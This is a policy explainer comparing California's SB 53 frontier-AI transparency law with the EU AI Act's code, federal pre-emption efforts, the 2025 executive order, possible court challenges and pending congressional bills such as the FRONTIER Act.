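Under the European code, a company gives its full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The company publishes summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. In California, the company instead publishes its framework and report, and the state doesn't automatically get the parts the company blacks out.

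A company therefore can't satisfy SB 53 by sending its documents to the EU's AI Office, or the code by publishing a redacted version. It can write one detailed document for the AI Office and publish a shorter version that covers everything California requires. OpenAI does roughly this. Its Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the public summary of its European framework.

The risk is that a company puts its precise promises only in the confidential version. Alder might tell the AI Office that its filters must block 95% of dangerous requests but tell the public only that they must be "highly effective". If it then released a model whose filters blocked 93%, the Commission could see that it had missed its target. In California, Alder would probably have complied with its published framework, and the Attorney General would need a subpoena to learn about the 95% target.

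The AI Office should also receive reports on models that SB 53 misses, because the AI Act's computing threshold is ten times lower. Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates put Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4.5 between the two thresholds. The Act also expressly counts computing used to generate synthetic training data; SB 53 is unclear on this point. But the Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market, while SB 53 also covers models used only inside the company, at least through the internal-use summaries.

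Under the code, a company has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category seems to fit the Hugging Face breach much better than anything in SB 53, at least for a model that was already on sale in Europe.

Europe's maximum fines are also much larger. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to 3% of that, or $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Birch, the imaginary start-up that faces no fine under SB 53, could owe up to €15 million if it sold its model in Europe.

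### Which law gives way?

SB 53 pre-empts, or overrides, local rules adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore can't require OpenAI to hire a safety auditor, but it can still apply its building code to OpenAI's offices.

According to the text on AGORA, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, which would be true anyway under the US Constitution. It also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If Alder built a model for the Defense Department under a contract that prohibited publishing test results, it wouldn't have to include those results in a transparency report.

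Under SB 53, a developer can choose to follow a federal standard instead of California's only for incident reporting, not for frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard then meets California's incident-reporting rules by following it. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks SB 53, so California could fine it for ignoring federal guidance that no federal agency can enforce. Cal OES isn't known to have designated any standard yet.

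The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state might not learn of incidents. New York has a similar option but requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

### What can the executive order do?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband program money that isn't needed for building networks.

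An executive order instructs federal officials and doesn't repeal state laws. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can override a state law. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized news outlets for reporting that the order had blocked states from passing AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), likewise argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

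The task force can sue a state, or support a company that does, but a judge decides whether the state law stays in force. The federal government doesn't need a judge's approval before withholding money, but California could challenge the withholding because Congress sets the terms of federal grants and the president can't freely add new ones.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly pre-empts laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law. SB 53 would be harder to pre-empt this way than Colorado's act, because it mostly requires companies to publish documents and follow their own plans, and it's difficult to see which federal rule that conflicts with.

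Even so, lawsuits can have an effect before a court decides them. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before a ruling, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC says the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to replace the act, though they may not have been the only reason.

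### Has anyone challenged SB 53 in court?

Neither a company nor the Justice Department appears to have sued to block SB 53 by early December 2026. Most large developers were already publishing much of what the law requires, and a company that sued to avoid describing its safety practices would attract bad publicity. The Justice Department doesn't have that problem, but it would need a legal argument, and there are three obvious ones.

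**Pre-emption** is the weakest for now, because there is no federal statute on frontier AI for SB 53 to conflict with.

A challenge based on **interstate commerce** is a little stronger. The Constitution limits how far a state may burden trade with other states, and SB 53 affects companies and customers nationwide. But the law treats California and out-of-state companies alike, and in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork sales, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

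Free speech is probably the most serious ground for challenging SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and deal with hate speech and similar content, because those parts compelled the companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions about catastrophic risk. California would answer that the law requires facts about the company's own tests and procedures. That seems right for most of a transparency report, but it's less clear for a framework, in which a company has to explain which abilities it considers dangerous. If a court struck down one duty, the parts of SB 53 that can work without it would stay in force.

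### The bills in Congress

In 2025, Congress rejected two attempts to override state AI laws. Senators removed the first from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and congressional leaders left the second out of the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). The second would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules.

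On 20 March 2026 the White House published an outline for a national law and asked Congress to pass one by the end of the year (Proskauer, a law firm, 2026). Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The bill closest to SB 53 comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

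They began in June with a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July they introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026)).

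According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI companies over how they disclose risks, how outsiders audit them and how they report incidents, which covers nearly everything SB 53 does. "New" could mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would stay in force but California couldn't add compulsory audits. It could also mean anything beyond the federal requirements, in which case most of SB 53 would be preempted. Attorney General Bonta's case against OpenAI could probably continue under either reading, because he announced it under generally applicable laws, which the bill preserves.

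On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. A federal floor would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones alone. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 72 hours, it would displace California's 15-day deadline but not the 48-hour one that the state's own recommendations proposed in November. A state law that is stricter on audits but weaker on deadlines is a harder case. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would be more sensible than asking which is more protective overall, but Congress would have to write that into the bill.

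Anthropic has been promoting its own draft of a federal bill. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would let the government stop a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators wouldn't need a license. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill in Congress. It would still go further than SB 53 in one respect, because SB 53 doesn't let California block a model at all. But it would also override some state laws, and Anthropic admitted that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

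None of these proposals has become law. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers. They expect the election to make a federal standard more likely but not to end the patchwork of state laws. President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

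### One national rule, or state laws until there is one?

The best argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks are national. A pandemic or a cyberattack on the power grid would do harm beyond California, and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons scientists needed to judge some of these dangers. It also makes little sense for three state offices to hire separately from the same small pool of experts. And voters in the other 47 states have no say in laws that shape how companies build models for the whole country.

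The three states' frontier AI laws share most of their definitions and duties, so companies' more common complaint, about a patchwork of different rules, is fairly weak at present. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls these shared rules a de facto national compliance standard. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could avoid all of them.

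The complaint will become stronger if the states adopt different audit rules. California is considering assigning auditors to companies, while Illinois lets each company hire its own. Alder might then have to pay two teams to check the same framework. The states could avoid this by accepting each other's audits, but they are not required to.

The case for state laws is mainly that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. States have also learned from each other. New York gave companies 72 hours to report incidents, down from California's 15 days, and Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. A federal ban on state laws in 2025 would have prevented this, and companies would have less reason to accept a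 federal law if they had no state laws to escape.

The states have good reason to keep their laws until a federal one takes effect. Whether they should give up their laws after that depends on what the federal law requires. A federal law with compulsory audits, quick incident reports and a well-staffed regulator would be better than SB 53, even if it replaced SB 53. A federal law that only repeated SB 53's disclosure duties and barred states from adding to them would leave the states worse off, because it would end the Illinois audits before anyone knew whether they work.
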